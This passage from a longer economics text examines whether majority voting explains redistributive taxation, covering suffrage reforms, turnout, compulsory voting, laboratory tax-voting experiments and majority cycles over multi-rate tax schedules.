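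This only partly supports the majority-rule account. In about four democracies out of ten, a majority wanted policy to move in a particular direction. The difference between democracies and non-democracies lost statistical significance when Corneo and Neher compared each country only with itself, and they do not claim that democracy caused the difference. Someone with no firm view may also answer 5 or 6. And people may come to like the policies they live with. Luebker argues that successful welfare states build support for redistribution. If so, policy can match opinion without having followed it.

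The income model is useful because it predicts taxes from data that every statistical office collects. If researchers rescue the theory by letting preferences depend on anything, they can no longer use it to predict what will happen when inequality rises, and must ask people what they want each time.

### Which part of the model fails

For inequality to raise redistribution through voting, more people must want redistribution as inequality rises, they must vote for parties that offer it, and those parties must enact it. Researchers disagree about the first step. Márquez Romo and Marcos-Marné, who set out these steps in *Rising inequality undermines policy-makers' support for redistribution in Latin America*, cite studies from Europe and Latin America in which rising inequality increased public support for redistribution. But Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on the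 same question in *What do people value in equality?* and concluded that demand had stagnated despite growing inequality, even among people at the bottom.

Even if higher inequality makes the median voter want more redistribution, legislators may become less willing to provide it. Márquez Romo and Marcos-Marné used surveys of more than 2,300 legislators in 18 Latin American countries from 2010 to 2018. They found that legislators were less supportive of state action to reduce inequality when inequality was higher. The pattern was stronger on the right but also appeared on the left.

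The evidence refutes the prediction that, among rich democracies, a higher ratio of mean to median income reliably brings more redistribution. It also makes it hard to assume, without checking, that the person with the median income is the decisive voter. It does not refute Black's theorem, which is not about income, or show that the median earner's interests have no effect on policy. In a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Boskin and colleagues studied American states over a quarter of a century. They used outside shocks, such as changes in import competition and commodity prices, to isolate shifts in market income that tax policy had not caused. They found that state and federal taxes and transfers together offset part of these shifts, and offset the most for the middle fifth of households.

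## Changes in who votes: suffrage, turnout and compulsory voting

When a country gives more people the vote, the decisive voter can change while everyone's income stays the same. In the five-household example, extending the vote from the three richest households to all five raises the winning tax rate from zero to one third. A change in the electorate is therefore a cleaner test of the median-voter model than a change in inequality, which can raise measured redistribution even if nobody votes for a new tax.

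The prediction is also firmer. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) compares two societies, each with three equally large groups. The groups' incomes are 2, 3 and 7 in the first society, and 0, 4 and 8 in the second. Both societies have a mean income of 4, but the second is more unequal. With the simple loss formula used earlier, the median voter in the first society wants a tax rate of 1 − 3/4, or 25%. The median voter in the second has the mean income and wants a rate of zero, so a more unequal society can vote for a lower tax.

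Giving the vote to poorer people cannot have this perverse effect in the model, because it lowers the median income among voters, so the winning tax rate either rises or stays the same. The rate stays the same if the decisive voters before and after the change both have at least the mean income, because both then want a rate of zero.

### Why elites extended the vote

Countries do not choose their electorates at random, which complicates the test. Rich voters had a strong reason to keep poorer people from voting if they expected them to raise taxes on the rich. Yet most Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

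Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise?*, argue that the threat of revolution forced Western elites to extend the vote. An elite could instead offer the poor money, but the poor had little reason to trust the offer because the elite could stop paying once the unrest died down. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of redistribution more believable because it changes who decides on taxes in later years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, describes a similar commitment problem as the reason inefficient political institutions often persist. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to their formal model, which concerned the original paper's first proposition, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020).

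Other explanations for extending the suffrage lead to different expectations about taxes. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, ask why the British elite allowed democratisation when it held power. They emphasise the provision of public goods, which could benefit members of the elite too. Ansell and Samuels (2010), cited by Bellani and Ursprung, see democratisation as an attempt by rising economic groups to protect themselves from a predatory state. People who wanted the vote for that reason might not have wanted higher taxes.

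If the revolution theory is right, a simple comparison of taxes before and after a suffrage reform could overstate the effect of the vote, because fear of unrest might have led the elite to spend more on the poor even without the reform. The comparison can also understate the effect, because democracy may add little where an autocrat has already redistributed to stay in power. As examples of such redistribution, Acemoglu and colleagues cite the Shah of Iran's land reform in 1963 and the Peruvian military government's reforms in the early 1970s.

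### Countries that became democratic after 1960

Acemoglu and colleagues classified 184 countries as democratic or undemocratic in each year from 1960 to 2010, and examined how tax revenue changed when a country switched. They compared each country with itself at five-year intervals and allowed for changes that affected all countries at once. They also controlled for each country's earlier tax revenue, because taxes change slowly, and for its income per person, because richer countries are more likely to be democratic.

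In one of their main estimates, democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income by 11.7% after five years. About 27% of any change carried over from one five-year period to the next, so the long-run effect was 11.7/(1 − 0.27), or 16%. These are percentages of the tax share itself, so a country that collected 16% of national income in tax would collect about 18.6% in the long run.

Taxes did not rise unusually before democratisation, which is some evidence that the countries were not already expanding their governments. Most other versions of the estimate gave long-run effects between 15% and 26%, though one was not statistically significant. Acemoglu and colleagues present the result as a robust correlation rather than a causal effect, because something else may have changed at the same time as the political system.

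Acemoglu and colleagues found no comparable effect on inequality. In one of their estimates, democracy lowered the Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers by 2 points within five years, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect. This may be partly because data on inequality are worse than data on taxes. Taxes can also rise without making incomes more equal. The government may spend the money on people who are not poor, and the old elite may keep much of its influence through lobbying, control of political parties or threats to move its capital abroad. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democratisation tended to raise inequality in countries where a few people owned most of the land, which they interpret as evidence that landowners had partly captured the new democracies.

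Democracy can also make market incomes more unequal. Under apartheid, South African law kept black workers out of many skilled jobs. When these restrictions ended, some black South Africans could earn far more than before while others remained poor. Inequality in South Africa rose between 1990 and 2000, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this was probably part of the reason.

The tax share is a poor measure of progressivity. A government could raise it by 16% with a sales tax that takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. The result therefore supports the claim that democracies collect more tax, but is weak evidence about who pays it.

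### Poor voters and women in the American states

Some American states required people to pay a poll tax or pass a literacy test to vote. These rules kept many poor people from voting, and Southern states used them to exclude black citizens. *The Effect of the Expansion of the Voting Franchise on the Size of Government* (Husted and Kenny, 1997) studied 46 states from 1950 to 1988, a period in which the rules disappeared. Turnout rose, particularly among the poor, so the decisive voter became poorer. Welfare spending rose sharply, but other spending did not change.

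This is close to what the median-voter model implies, since welfare is the part of state spending that most directly moves income to poorer people. But Acemoglu and colleagues, who review this research, report that Besley, Persson and Sturm (2010) also linked the reforms to stronger competition between Republicans and Democrats. That competition reduced tax revenue relative to state income and moved spending towards infrastructure. A poorer electorate may therefore get more welfare without government as a whole growing.

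The vote also affected which groups received public money. Naidu (2011) studied the period after Reconstruction, when Southern states took the vote away from black citizens. The number of teachers per student fell by 10% to 23% in black schools, with no significant change in white schools. Cascio and Washington (2012) studied the later return of voting rights and found that states transferred more money to the counties where many people had been unable to vote. The median-voter model cannot capture this because everyone in it receives the same transfer, whereas real governments can direct money to people who vote and neglect those who cannot.

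Women's suffrage added far more voters than the end of poll taxes, but its predicted effect on taxes is less obvious. Suppose each of the five households consists of a man and a woman who share its income. Giving women the vote would double the number of voters at every income, so the winning tax rate would stay at one third. The rate would change only if women wanted a different rate from men in the same household.

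Lott and Kenny (1999), in *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?*, suggest several reasons why women might support progressive taxes and transfers more than men. Women tended to earn less than men and to be more averse to risk. A married woman who had given up paid work to raise children could lose most of her income in a divorce, so she might support them as insurance even if her husband was well paid.

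Lott and Kenny studied 48 states from 1870 to 1940. Twenty-nine had given women the vote before the Nineteenth Amendment required it in 1920, so the timing varied widely. They first estimated how much suffrage raised turnout, and then how state finances changed with the additional turnout. They estimated that suffrage raised state spending per person by 14% immediately, 21% after 25 years and 28% after 45 years, as more women began to vote.

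Lott and Kenny found similar effects in states that chose suffrage and in the twelve states that had not approved the amendment but had to let women vote anyway. This makes it less likely that a general move towards bigger government caused both suffrage and higher spending. The First World War is not a convincing explanation either, because in the states where women first voted in 1920, spending kept falling for at least a year after the war.

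The estimates still have weaknesses. The effect on total spending was statistically significant, but the effects on education, social services and highways were not. Those three categories made up only 41% of spending, so the increase may have occurred elsewhere. When Lott and Kenny removed transport spending and years with extreme changes, the estimate shrank and fell just short of the usual significance threshold. Suffrage also accounted for only about 16% of the growth in state spending between 1913 and 1922.

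Their study measures how much states spent, and it does not establish that women's votes made taxes more progressive. Miller (2008), who also studied suffrage in the United States, found a large and immediate increase in local public health spending. This is a plausible example of women changing what governments bought, but it does not show a change in how the tax burden fell on rich and poor.

### Top tax rates and mass warfare

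In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage studied progressivity directly by comparing top income tax rates in countries that mobilised large armies for the First World War with rates in countries that did not. Top rates rose much further in the countries that mobilised, and mobilisation explained the timing of the increases better than the spread of voting rights did.

They explain the difference with an argument about fairness. When a government conscripts young men, most of whom own little, people are more willing to demand that the rich contribute their wealth. This argument is weaker in peacetime. On this view, a broad electorate supports very high taxes on the rich only if it has some reason to think that the rich owe more than they already pay.

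Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of foreign wars on total tax revenue after 1960. This is compatible with the evidence that wars of mass conscription raised top tax rates, since few wars after 1960 required mass conscription, and a government can raise its top rate without collecting much more tax overall. Acemoglu and colleagues have a stronger objection to an earlier paper by Scheve and Stasavage (2009), which controlled for education and found little effect of suffrage on the income share of the rich. If democracy makes incomes more equal by expanding schooling, comparing countries with the same level of schooling will hide part of its effect. This objection does not apply in the same way to the evidence on wartime tax rates, and that evidence is a serious problem for any claim that suffrage alone produced progressive taxation.

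### People who can vote but do not

Turnout can change the decisive voter even when every adult has the right to vote. Suppose each of the five households represents 100 people, and turnout is 40% in each of the two poorest groups, 60% in the middle group and 80% in each of the two richest. Only 140 of the 300 voters then come from the three poorest groups, so the median voter is in the group on 60 thousand and the winning tax rate is zero. If everybody voted, the rate would again be one third.

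Making it easier to vote should therefore help the poor, and evidence from Brazil suggests that it can. In the 1990s, Brazil introduced electronic voting, which made it much easier for people who could not read to cast a valid vote. Fujiwara compared places that received the machines at different times. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, discussing a 2011 version of his study, governments spent more on things that benefit the poor, particularly health care, after the machines arrived, and infant mortality fell. People who could not read already had the legal right to vote, so the change came from their ability to use it.

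Compulsory voting tends to raise turnout more than easier ballots do. Fowler (2013) studied its introduction in Australia, where the states adopted it at different times. Turnout rose by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points. He also compared Australia with other rich countries and found that compulsory voting increased its spending on pensions. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016) studied the Swiss canton of Vaud, which for a time fined people who did not vote. They found that the law raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 points.

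In Austria, by contrast, Hoffman, León and Lombardi (2017) found no evidence that compulsory voting changed election results or the level or composition of public spending, even though it raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. Their estimates rely on Austrian states having introduced and abolished compulsory voting at different times.

One difference is the number of new voters. If turnout rises from 80% to 90%, existing voters split evenly between left and right, and 60% of new voters choose the left, the left's share of the vote rises only from 50% to about 51%, because new voters are just one ninth of the total. A 24-point increase gives new voters more influence, but if turnout rose from 60% to 84% and existing voters split evenly, about three quarters of the new voters would still have to choose Labor to raise its share by 7 points. The size of the Australian effect suggests that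 previous nonvoters were very different from voters, or that the parties and existing voters also changed their behaviour.

The Austrian laws seem to have brought in people with less definite views. Hoffman and colleagues found that the additional voters were more likely to be nonpartisan, to have little interest in politics and to know little about it. If such people vote much like everyone else, or almost at random, the median voter's preference hardly changes. This fits what Corneo and Neher found, that differences between likely voters and likely non-voters did not explain why redistribution in democracies departs from the median preference.

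How new voters affect policy also depends on the type of vote. People in Vaud voted directly on policies, so new voters could change a result without any politician's help. In Austria, new voters could affect spending only through parties, which had to notice them and think them worth pursuing.

### When tax proposals change turnout

Turnout may also depend on the taxes that parties propose. If two parties offer similar taxes, their supporters have less reason to vote. Bierbrauer, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2022) model this in *Taxes and Turnout* and show that higher turnout among the rich can go together with more redistribution.

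In their model, two parties each propose a tax. People care about the tax, but they also favor one party for other reasons, such as its history or its position on cultural issues. A party's base is the people who prefer it on balance. Voting takes effort, so members of the base vote in larger numbers when more depends on the result. A single vote almost never decides a large election, so the model assumes that some supporters feel a duty to follow the turnout rule that would be best for their side as a whole.

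Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the sizes of the two bases, and let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the stakes, meaning the total amount each party's supporters would gain from its victory. Party 1 has the best chance of winning when it makes this expression as large as possible:

(1 − λ) × ln(*B*₁/*B*₂) + λ × ln(*W*₁/*W*₂)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how quickly the cost of voting rises with turnout. When λ is close to 0, turnout hardly responds to the proposals and the party only tries to enlarge its base. When λ is 1, only the stakes matter. The party can then improve its chances by offering its supporters more, so that they turn out, or by making its victory less harmful to its opponents, so that they stay at home.

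Under certain technical conditions, both parties end up proposing the same tax. It is the tax that maximises a weighted sum of people's wellbeing, like the welfare functions in the opening section, except that the weights come from the parties' efforts to win. Suppose λ is 1, and let *s* be the share of an income group that would support party 1 if both parties proposed the same tax. The group's weight is:

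weight = *s*/*W*₁ + (1 − *s*)/*W*₂

Suppose party 1, the pro-market party, has the support of 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich, and the two groups are equal in size. If both parties' supporters are equally attached to their party, with *W*₁ and *W*₂ both equal to 1, each group has a weight of 1. If party 1's supporters become twice as attached, *W*₁ rises to 2. The weight of the poor becomes 0.3/2 + 0.7, or 0.85, and the weight of the rich becomes 0.7/2 + 0.3, or 0.65. A unit of wellbeing for a poor person then counts about 1.3 times as much as one for a rich person.

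Supporters of party 1, the party of the rich, turn out at twice the rate of party 2's, and the party becomes more likely to win. A higher tax keeps few of party 1's voters at home because they are strongly attached to it, but it gives party 2's lukewarm supporters less reason to vote. The rich therefore vote more and their party wins more often, but they pay higher taxes. An observer who applied the usual median-voter argument to the people who actually voted would predict lower taxes.

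Bierbrauer and colleagues show that the result also holds without a flat tax. If parties can propose any tax schedule that balances the budget, marginal rates rise at every income. If the schedule must follow a fixed formula and parties can choose only how quickly average and marginal rates rise with income, they choose a more progressive tax.

The main example is Germany under Angela Merkel. In 2005, her Christian Democrats campaigned on a pro-market platform and nearly lost, despite a large lead in the polls. At the next three elections, they adopted many positions previously held by the Social Democrats. Their lead over the Social Democrats grew from 1 percentage point in 2005 to more than 10 in 2009 and later elections. Overall turnout fell to its lowest levels since the Second World War, and was lower among potential Social Democratic voters than among potential Christian Democratic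 ones.

Four elections in one country cannot establish the theory, particularly because the two parties governed together for much of this period, which could have discouraged Social Democratic voters for other reasons. Bierbrauer and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from Chen (2013), who found that Florida voters from the opposing party were less motivated to turn out against an incumbent who had delivered hurricane aid to them. This supports the idea that benefits can discourage opponents from voting, though it concerns disaster relief rather than taxes.

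The model gives another reason why compulsory voting might have little effect on taxes. Compulsory voting brings more poor people to the polls, which should raise the winning tax rate. But a leading pro-market party can then no longer win by keeping its opponents at home, so it loses one of its reasons to offer them higher taxes on the rich. The two effects could partly cancel out, so a researcher who looked only at the final tax rate might conclude that turnout did not matter.

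## Laboratory votes on redistributive taxes

In a laboratory vote on taxes, researchers assign each participant an income in a small economy, let the group choose a tax rate, and pay everyone in cash according to the result. Because the researchers also set the cost of taxation and the voting rule, the median-voter model predicts an exact tax rate, which they can compare with the group's choice.

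In the laboratory, researchers can also change inequality while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with countries. Some of the model's assumptions hold by design, because everyone must vote and the ballot offers a single flat rate. The open questions are whether people vote for the rate that pays them most and whether they foresee how others will respond to it.

### Five workers and a flat tax

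Agranov and Palfrey (2015), in *Equilibrium tax rates and income redistribution*, recreated the Romer–Meltzer–Richard model with 228 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each group had five workers with different productivities. A worker with productivity *w* who supplies *x* units of labour earns *w* × *x*, and labour has a cost of *x*²/2. With a tax rate of *t*:

payoff = (1 − *t*) × *w* × *x* − *x*²/2 + one fifth of all tax collected

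A worker with productivity *w* who faces tax rate *t* earns the most by supplying (1 − 0.8*t*) × *w* units. The tax rate is multiplied by 0.8 rather than 1 because workers get back a fifth of their own tax. A worker with a productivity of 10 should supply 10 units if there is no tax and 6 units if the rate is 50%.

In the low-inequality groups, the workers' productivities were 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. In the high-inequality groups, the top worker's productivity was 35 instead of 18. The median worker was equally productive in both, but had more to gain from a tax in the high-inequality groups because the top worker was richer. The table shows the tax rate that would give each worker the highest payoff.

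| Worker's productivity | Favourite rate, low inequality | Favourite rate, high inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 62% |
| 6 | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | 28% | 53% |
| 14 | 0% | 37% |
| 18 or 35 | 0% | 0% |

Participants first worked for ten rounds under tax rates the researchers set, from 5% to 90%, to learn how taxes affected everyone's work. They then chose the rate themselves for ten rounds. In some groups, each worker proposed a rate and the median proposal applied. In others, two extra students acted as candidates and each proposed a rate. The workers voted, and only the winning candidate was paid.

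The average tax rate was 26% in the low-inequality groups, where the model predicted 28%, and 50% in the high-inequality groups, where it predicted 53%. Neither difference was statistically significant. With high inequality, groups with candidates chose 54% on average and groups without them chose 47%. This difference wasn't significant either, but only seven of the high-inequality groups had candidates, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

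Most workers also supplied about as much labour as the model predicted. The exception was the worker with a productivity of 35, who supplied almost 3 units less than was best for her. As a result, total income in the high-inequality groups was 9% below the prediction. Agranov and Palfrey could not explain this by selfishness, altruism or a dislike of inequality.

The interests of the worker with median productivity predicted the average tax rate better than they predicted individual votes. In the groups without candidates, this worker made the median proposal in 52% of rounds when inequality was high and 58% when it was low. Tax rates also varied a lot between groups in the same treatment, and the model's predictions accounted for only 28% of the variation across all groups.

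Agranov and Palfrey also describe an experiment by Großer and Reuben (2013) in which a tax did not reduce total income. Participants earned money by trading, and the median voter was poor. The groups chose rates close to 100%, as the model predicts in that case.

These results show that greater inequality at the top can raise the tax when everyone votes on a single rate and has practised under many different rates. They are compatible with the finding by Machtei, Huber and Stephens that more unequal rich democracies redistribute less. If inequality does not have the same effect across countries, a likely reason is that their elections do not meet these conditions.

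### When a few fair-minded voters change the result

Many people will give up some money to make an outcome fairer. Researchers often describe this with a formula by Fehr and Schmidt (1999):

wellbeing = own income − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

The average shortfall is how far a person's income is below other people's, averaged over everyone else, counting zero for those who are no richer. The average lead is how far the person's income is above other people's, averaged over everyone else, counting zero for those who are no poorer. The numbers α and β measure how much the person dislikes being behind and being ahead, respectively, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β.

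Agranov and Palfrey estimated α and β from their participants' proposals and found that both were about zero. But they assumed that all participants had the same values, so they could have missed a few fair-minded people among selfish ones.

Tyran and Sausgruber's working paper *A Little Fairness may Induce a Lot of Redistribution in Democracy* (2002, published as an article in 2006) reports an experiment in which participants voted for or against a fixed transfer from rich to poor that did not reduce total income. A model in which voters dislike inequality predicted the outcomes far better than a model of strict self-interest did.

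Whether such preferences change a tax depends on who holds them and who else votes. In the five-household example, the household on 60 thousand wants a rate of zero if it cares only about its own income, but might want 20% if it considers some redistribution fair. If only the three richest households vote, this change makes their preferred rates 0%, 20% and 33.3%, and the winning rate rises from zero to 20%. If all five vote, the winning rate is 33.3% unless this household wants a higher rate than that.

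In *Inequality Aversion and Voting on Redistribution*, Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran (2011) ran an experiment with 180 students in Innsbruck. In the main treatments, groups of five voted on a level of redistribution from 0 to 21, and the median vote applied to everyone in the group. Rich participants earned the most at level 1, where they received 200 points and poor participants received 60. Poor participants earned the most at level 8, where they received 92 points and rich participants received 132. Levels above 8 made incomes more equal but shrank the total so much that even the poor earned less.

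| Group | Level if everyone is selfish | Average level chosen | Results that matched the selfish prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rich, two poor | 1 | 3.72 | 46% |
| Two rich, three poor | 8 | 7.96 | 95% |

In the groups with a poor majority, rich participants voted for level 1 only 32% of the time. Their generosity had no effect on the results because the poor majority already wanted more redistribution than they did. The results alone could therefore suggest that everyone in these groups was selfish.

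Suppose one person in five is fair-minded, and fair-minded rich people want a level above 1 but no higher than 8. A group with three rich members then has a 49% chance of including at least one who is fair-minded, which is enough to raise the level. In a group with three poor members, all three would have to be fair-minded to push the level above 8, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

Rich participants seem to have voted more generously when they expected their vote not to matter. In another set of groups, the researchers applied one vote picked at random, so every participant had a one-in-five chance of deciding the outcome. Rich participants in groups with a poor majority voted for level 1.5 on average, compared with 3.9 under majority voting. In groups with a rich majority, the averages were 1.3 and 2.6, but this difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear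 how much the rich would have given up if each had been sure of deciding the result.

Most electorates resemble the laboratory groups with a poor majority, so rich voters' concern for fairness may affect how they vote without affecting the tax. That concern could matter more where low turnout among the poor makes a richer voter decisive.

### Earned incomes and uncertain ones

People may also care how others became rich. Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, compared choices when incomes were arbitrary with choices when people had earned them. According to Agranov and Palfrey, participants wanted substantially less redistribution when incomes depended on how well people performed a task. The same ratio of mean to median income can therefore lead to different votes, depending on whether people think the rich earned what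 they have. This fits Scheve and Stasavage's argument that support for very high top rates in wartime came from a sense that the rich owed more.

Durante and colleagues also varied the cost of taxation and whether the tax affected the person choosing it. Someone who picks a tax for other people cannot gain from it, so the choice shows what the person considers fair or efficient. Höchtl and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Durante and Putterman (2009) found that support for redistribution fell as it became more expensive for the person choosing or for the group.

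Support for redistribution can also be a form of insurance. Even a person who cares only about herself may want a high tax if she doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor. Höchtl and colleagues cite an experiment by Beckman and others (2002) in which people who did not know their own position accepted large losses in total income for greater equality. Support fell once they knew their position and had to contribute.

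Esarey, Salmon and Barrilleaux (2012) compared self-interest with ideology as explanations for the tax rates people want. Participants earned money by doing a task and answered survey questions about their political views, and the median vote set the group's tax rate. Agranov and Palfrey report that self-interest largely explained participants' preferred rates. So people may hold views about fairness and still vote mainly for their own income when they know what a tax will cost them.

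### Beliefs from outside the laboratory

In the median-voter model, voters know the mean income. Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic (2025), in *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization*, tested what happens when voters see only some of the others' incomes. They recruited 1,440 people online and put them in groups of 24. In each group, nine people started with about 200 points and fifteen with about 20. Participants voted on a flat tax in three rounds, the median vote won, and the group shared the revenue equally without any loss.

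The mean was about 87.5 points, so a poor participant would have 87.5 at a tax rate of 100%, but only about 37 at a rate of 25%. The poor had a majority and could have imposed complete equality, but most votes were close to the rates Americans pay, which the researchers put at 20–25% for most residents. The instructions described the choice as a vote on taxes, and Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that participants already had strong views about taxation. Conservatives, for example, voted for lower rates.

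Each participant could see the scores of only eight others. Groups chose the lowest taxes when the poor saw only poor people and the rich saw only rich people. A poor participant who sees only poor people may underestimate how much revenue a tax would raise. When the poor saw mostly rich people, many voted for a rate of 100%. They were also the least satisfied with their final scores, although they did relatively well.

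Poor participants voted for higher taxes in later rounds, after they had seen how much they gained from redistribution. Such learning may help explain why the votes in Agranov and Palfrey's experiment were much closer to the model's predictions. Their participants knew everyone's productivity, had an on-screen calculator and, unlike real voters, practised for ten rounds, each with a different tax rate, before choosing one.

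### Small stakes, small groups and single rates

The stakes in these experiments are small. Agranov and Palfrey paid about $32 on average for a two-hour session, including $10 for attending. In the Innsbruck experiment, a rich participant who accepted level 8 instead of level 1 gave up 68 points, or 34 cents, per round. She might be less generous if a tax increase cost her thousands of euros a year. Small stakes may therefore exaggerate concern for others, which makes Agranov and Palfrey's evidence of self-interest more convincing.

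Small groups may have the opposite effect. A person in a group of five has a good chance of deciding the result, whereas a voter in a national election has almost none, so voting generously costs her very little. Group size also changes the predicted tax. In a large population with the same mix of productivities as Agranov and Palfrey's groups, people would not get back a noticeable share of their own tax, so the median worker's favourite rates would be about 20% and 40%, instead of 28% and 53%.

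Students are also an unusual electorate, and Höchtl and colleagues warn that people in other cultures may view inequality differently. Productivities in the 2015 experiment stayed fixed for the whole session, so nobody could hope to become rich. Agranov and Palfrey (2020) studied what happens when people can move up or down and tax rates persist, in *The effects of income mobility and tax persistence on income redistribution*.

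Participants in these experiments usually choose only one number, which is the most serious limitation for studying progressivity. Agranov and Palfrey list progressive taxes among the questions they left open. Ackert, Martinez-Vazquez and Rider (2004) did have participants vote on progressive taxes. According to Höchtl and colleagues, some participants who did not benefit from a progressive tax still approved it if it did not reduce total income, but when it did, people voted mainly in their own interest.

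That experiment provides evidence about people's motives, but not about whether a majority would settle on one set of brackets. When each member of a group of five submits a single rate and the median applies, there is always a winner, so a majority cycle cannot appear. To look for cycles, researchers would have to let participants propose changes to several rates at once and vote on each new proposal against the last winner.

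## Why majority voting over full tax schedules may have no winner

A majority vote on several tax rates at once may have no winner at all. The problem is easiest to see without taxes.

Suppose a poor, a middle-income and a rich person must divide 100 by majority vote, and each cares only about their own share. With shares listed in that order, (50, 50, 0) loses to (60, 0, 40), because the poor and the rich person both get more. That division loses to (0, 45, 55), which gives the middle-income and the rich person more. But (0, 45, 55) loses to (50, 50, 0), which gives the poor and the middle-income person more. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another.

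Even if the list includes every possible division of the 100, none is a Condorcet winner. In any division somebody has a positive share, and the other two can outvote that person and split that share between them.

### The same cycle in tax brackets

If incomes are fixed, the poor and the rich cannot both gain at the expense of the middle under a flat tax with an equal transfer, because a higher rate moves money from everyone above the mean income to everyone below it. A schedule with more brackets makes such a coalition possible.

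The table shows the five households' incomes after tax and transfers, in thousands, under three taxes whose revenue is all returned in equal transfers. The flat tax and the top-rate tax are from the opening section. The flat tax is 30% on all income, and the top-rate tax is 25% on income up to 100 thousand and 55% above that. The middle-band tax is 60% on income between 30 and 40 thousand and 30% on all other income. Governments create similar bands when they withdraw a benefit as income rises.

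| Income | Flat tax | Top-rate tax | Middle-band tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 33 | 33.8 |
| 30 | 39 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| 40 | 46 | 48 | 44.8 |
| 60 | 60 | 63 | 58.8 |
| 150 | 123 | 115.5 | 121.8 |

The top-rate tax beats the flat tax by four votes to one. The middle-band tax beats the top-rate tax by three to two, because the two poorest households and the richest one prefer it. But the flat tax beats the middle-band tax by three to two, because the three richest households prefer it, so each tax loses to one of the others.

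Carbonell-Nicolau and Ok (2007), in *Voting over income taxation*, proved a general version of this result for fixed incomes. They allowed any schedule that raises enough revenue, as long as neither the tax nor after-tax income falls when income rises. If incomes are spread continuously over a range, then for every such schedule there is another that more people prefer than oppose. In practice, people change how much they earn in response to taxes. This limits how heavily a majority can tax a narrow group but doesn't generally remove the problem.

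### Plott's condition and McKelvey's theorem

Two general results from political theory explain why a winner is so unlikely when a policy has several parts. Charles Plott published the first in 1967. Let *x* be a list of tax rates and *u*ᵢ(*x*) the wellbeing of voter *i* under those rates. The gradient ∇*u*ᵢ(*x*) is an arrow that points in the direction in which voter *i* would most like to change the rates. Suppose the number of voters is odd, *x* is the favourite of exactly one of them, and the rates are not at any limit, such as zero. Then *x* can be a Condorcet winner only if the other voters form pairs in which:

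∇*u*ᵢ(*x*) = −*k* × ∇*u*ⱼ(*x*), for some positive number *k*

The two members of each pair must want to move in exactly opposite directions. If one wants to raise the bottom rate by one point for every two points on the top rate, the other must want to cut both in the same proportion. This condition is easy to meet with a single rate, which can only go up or down, but with two rates a slight change in one person's priorities is enough to violate it. Berliant and Gouveia (2024) cite this work in *On the Political Economy of Nonlinear Income Taxation* to support their view that a majority winner among general tax schedules is highly unlikely.

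Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 how far a vote can then wander. He assumed that policies have at least two dimensions and that voters prefer policies closer to their favourites. If there is no Condorcet winner, then for any two policies *x* and *y* there is a sequence of proposals

*x* = *z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₖ = *y*

in which a majority prefers each proposal to the one before it. Someone who controls the order of votes can therefore lead the group from any policy to any other.

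This can happen quickly. In the example of dividing the 100, two majority votes can raise the rich person's share from 0 to 99, although preferences there differ in form from those McKelvey assumed. If the initial division is (50, 50, 0), the poor and the rich person vote to replace it with (60, 0, 40), and the middle and the rich person then vote to replace that with (0, 1, 99).

The trick works only if people don't look ahead. If the poor person foresaw the second vote, she would reject (60, 0, 40). Carroll and colleagues describe the policies that can still win when voters look ahead, called the "uncovered set". This set excludes a policy X if some policy Y beats X and also beats everything X beats. The uncovered set can be much smaller than the set of all policies, so McKelvey's theorem shows what can happen when voters are short-sighted and the agenda setter is determined, not what usually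 happens.

Early economists who studied voting over taxes mostly avoided the problem by considering only linear taxes. Berliant and Gouveia place Duncan Foley's 1967 work mainly in this group, among models in which taxes do not discourage work. Romer's 1975 model also used a linear tax.

### One extra parameter

A quadratic tax has just one more parameter than a linear one:

net tax = *a* × *y*² + *b* × *y* + *c*

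The marginal rate is 2*ay* + *b*, so it rises with income if *a* is positive and falls if *a* is negative. Voters choose *a* and *b*, and the budget determines *c*. Suppose incomes are fixed, the government pays all the revenue back, and marginal rates must stay between 0% and 100%.

According to Curt, Litan and Filip (2010), in *A Mathematical Revisit of Modeling the Majority Voting on Fixed-Income Quadratic Taxations*, voters then fall into three groups. The poorest want to equalise incomes, a middle group wants marginal rates to rise as steeply as possible, and the richest want no tax. The dividing line between the poorest group and the middle group is:

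top income − √((top income − mean income)² + variance of incomes)

For the five households, the threshold is about 48.5 thousand. The household on 40 thousand is below it, so it votes with the two poorest and gives equalisation a majority of three. Plott's condition doesn't rule out this result, because equalisation is at the limit of what the rules allow.

But if the middle household earned 55 thousand instead of 40 thousand, the line would be at about 51.6 thousand and there would be no winner. The table shows what each household would have left under three quadratic taxes. The marginal rate rises from 0% at zero income to 100% at 150 thousand in the rising-rate tax, and falls from 100% to 25% in the falling-rate tax.

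| Income | Equalisation | Rising-rate tax | Falling-rate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 39.0 | 48.8 |
| 30 | 63 | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| 55 | 63 | 65.2 | 55.4 |
| 60 | 63 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| 150 | 63 | 95.3 | 104.0 |

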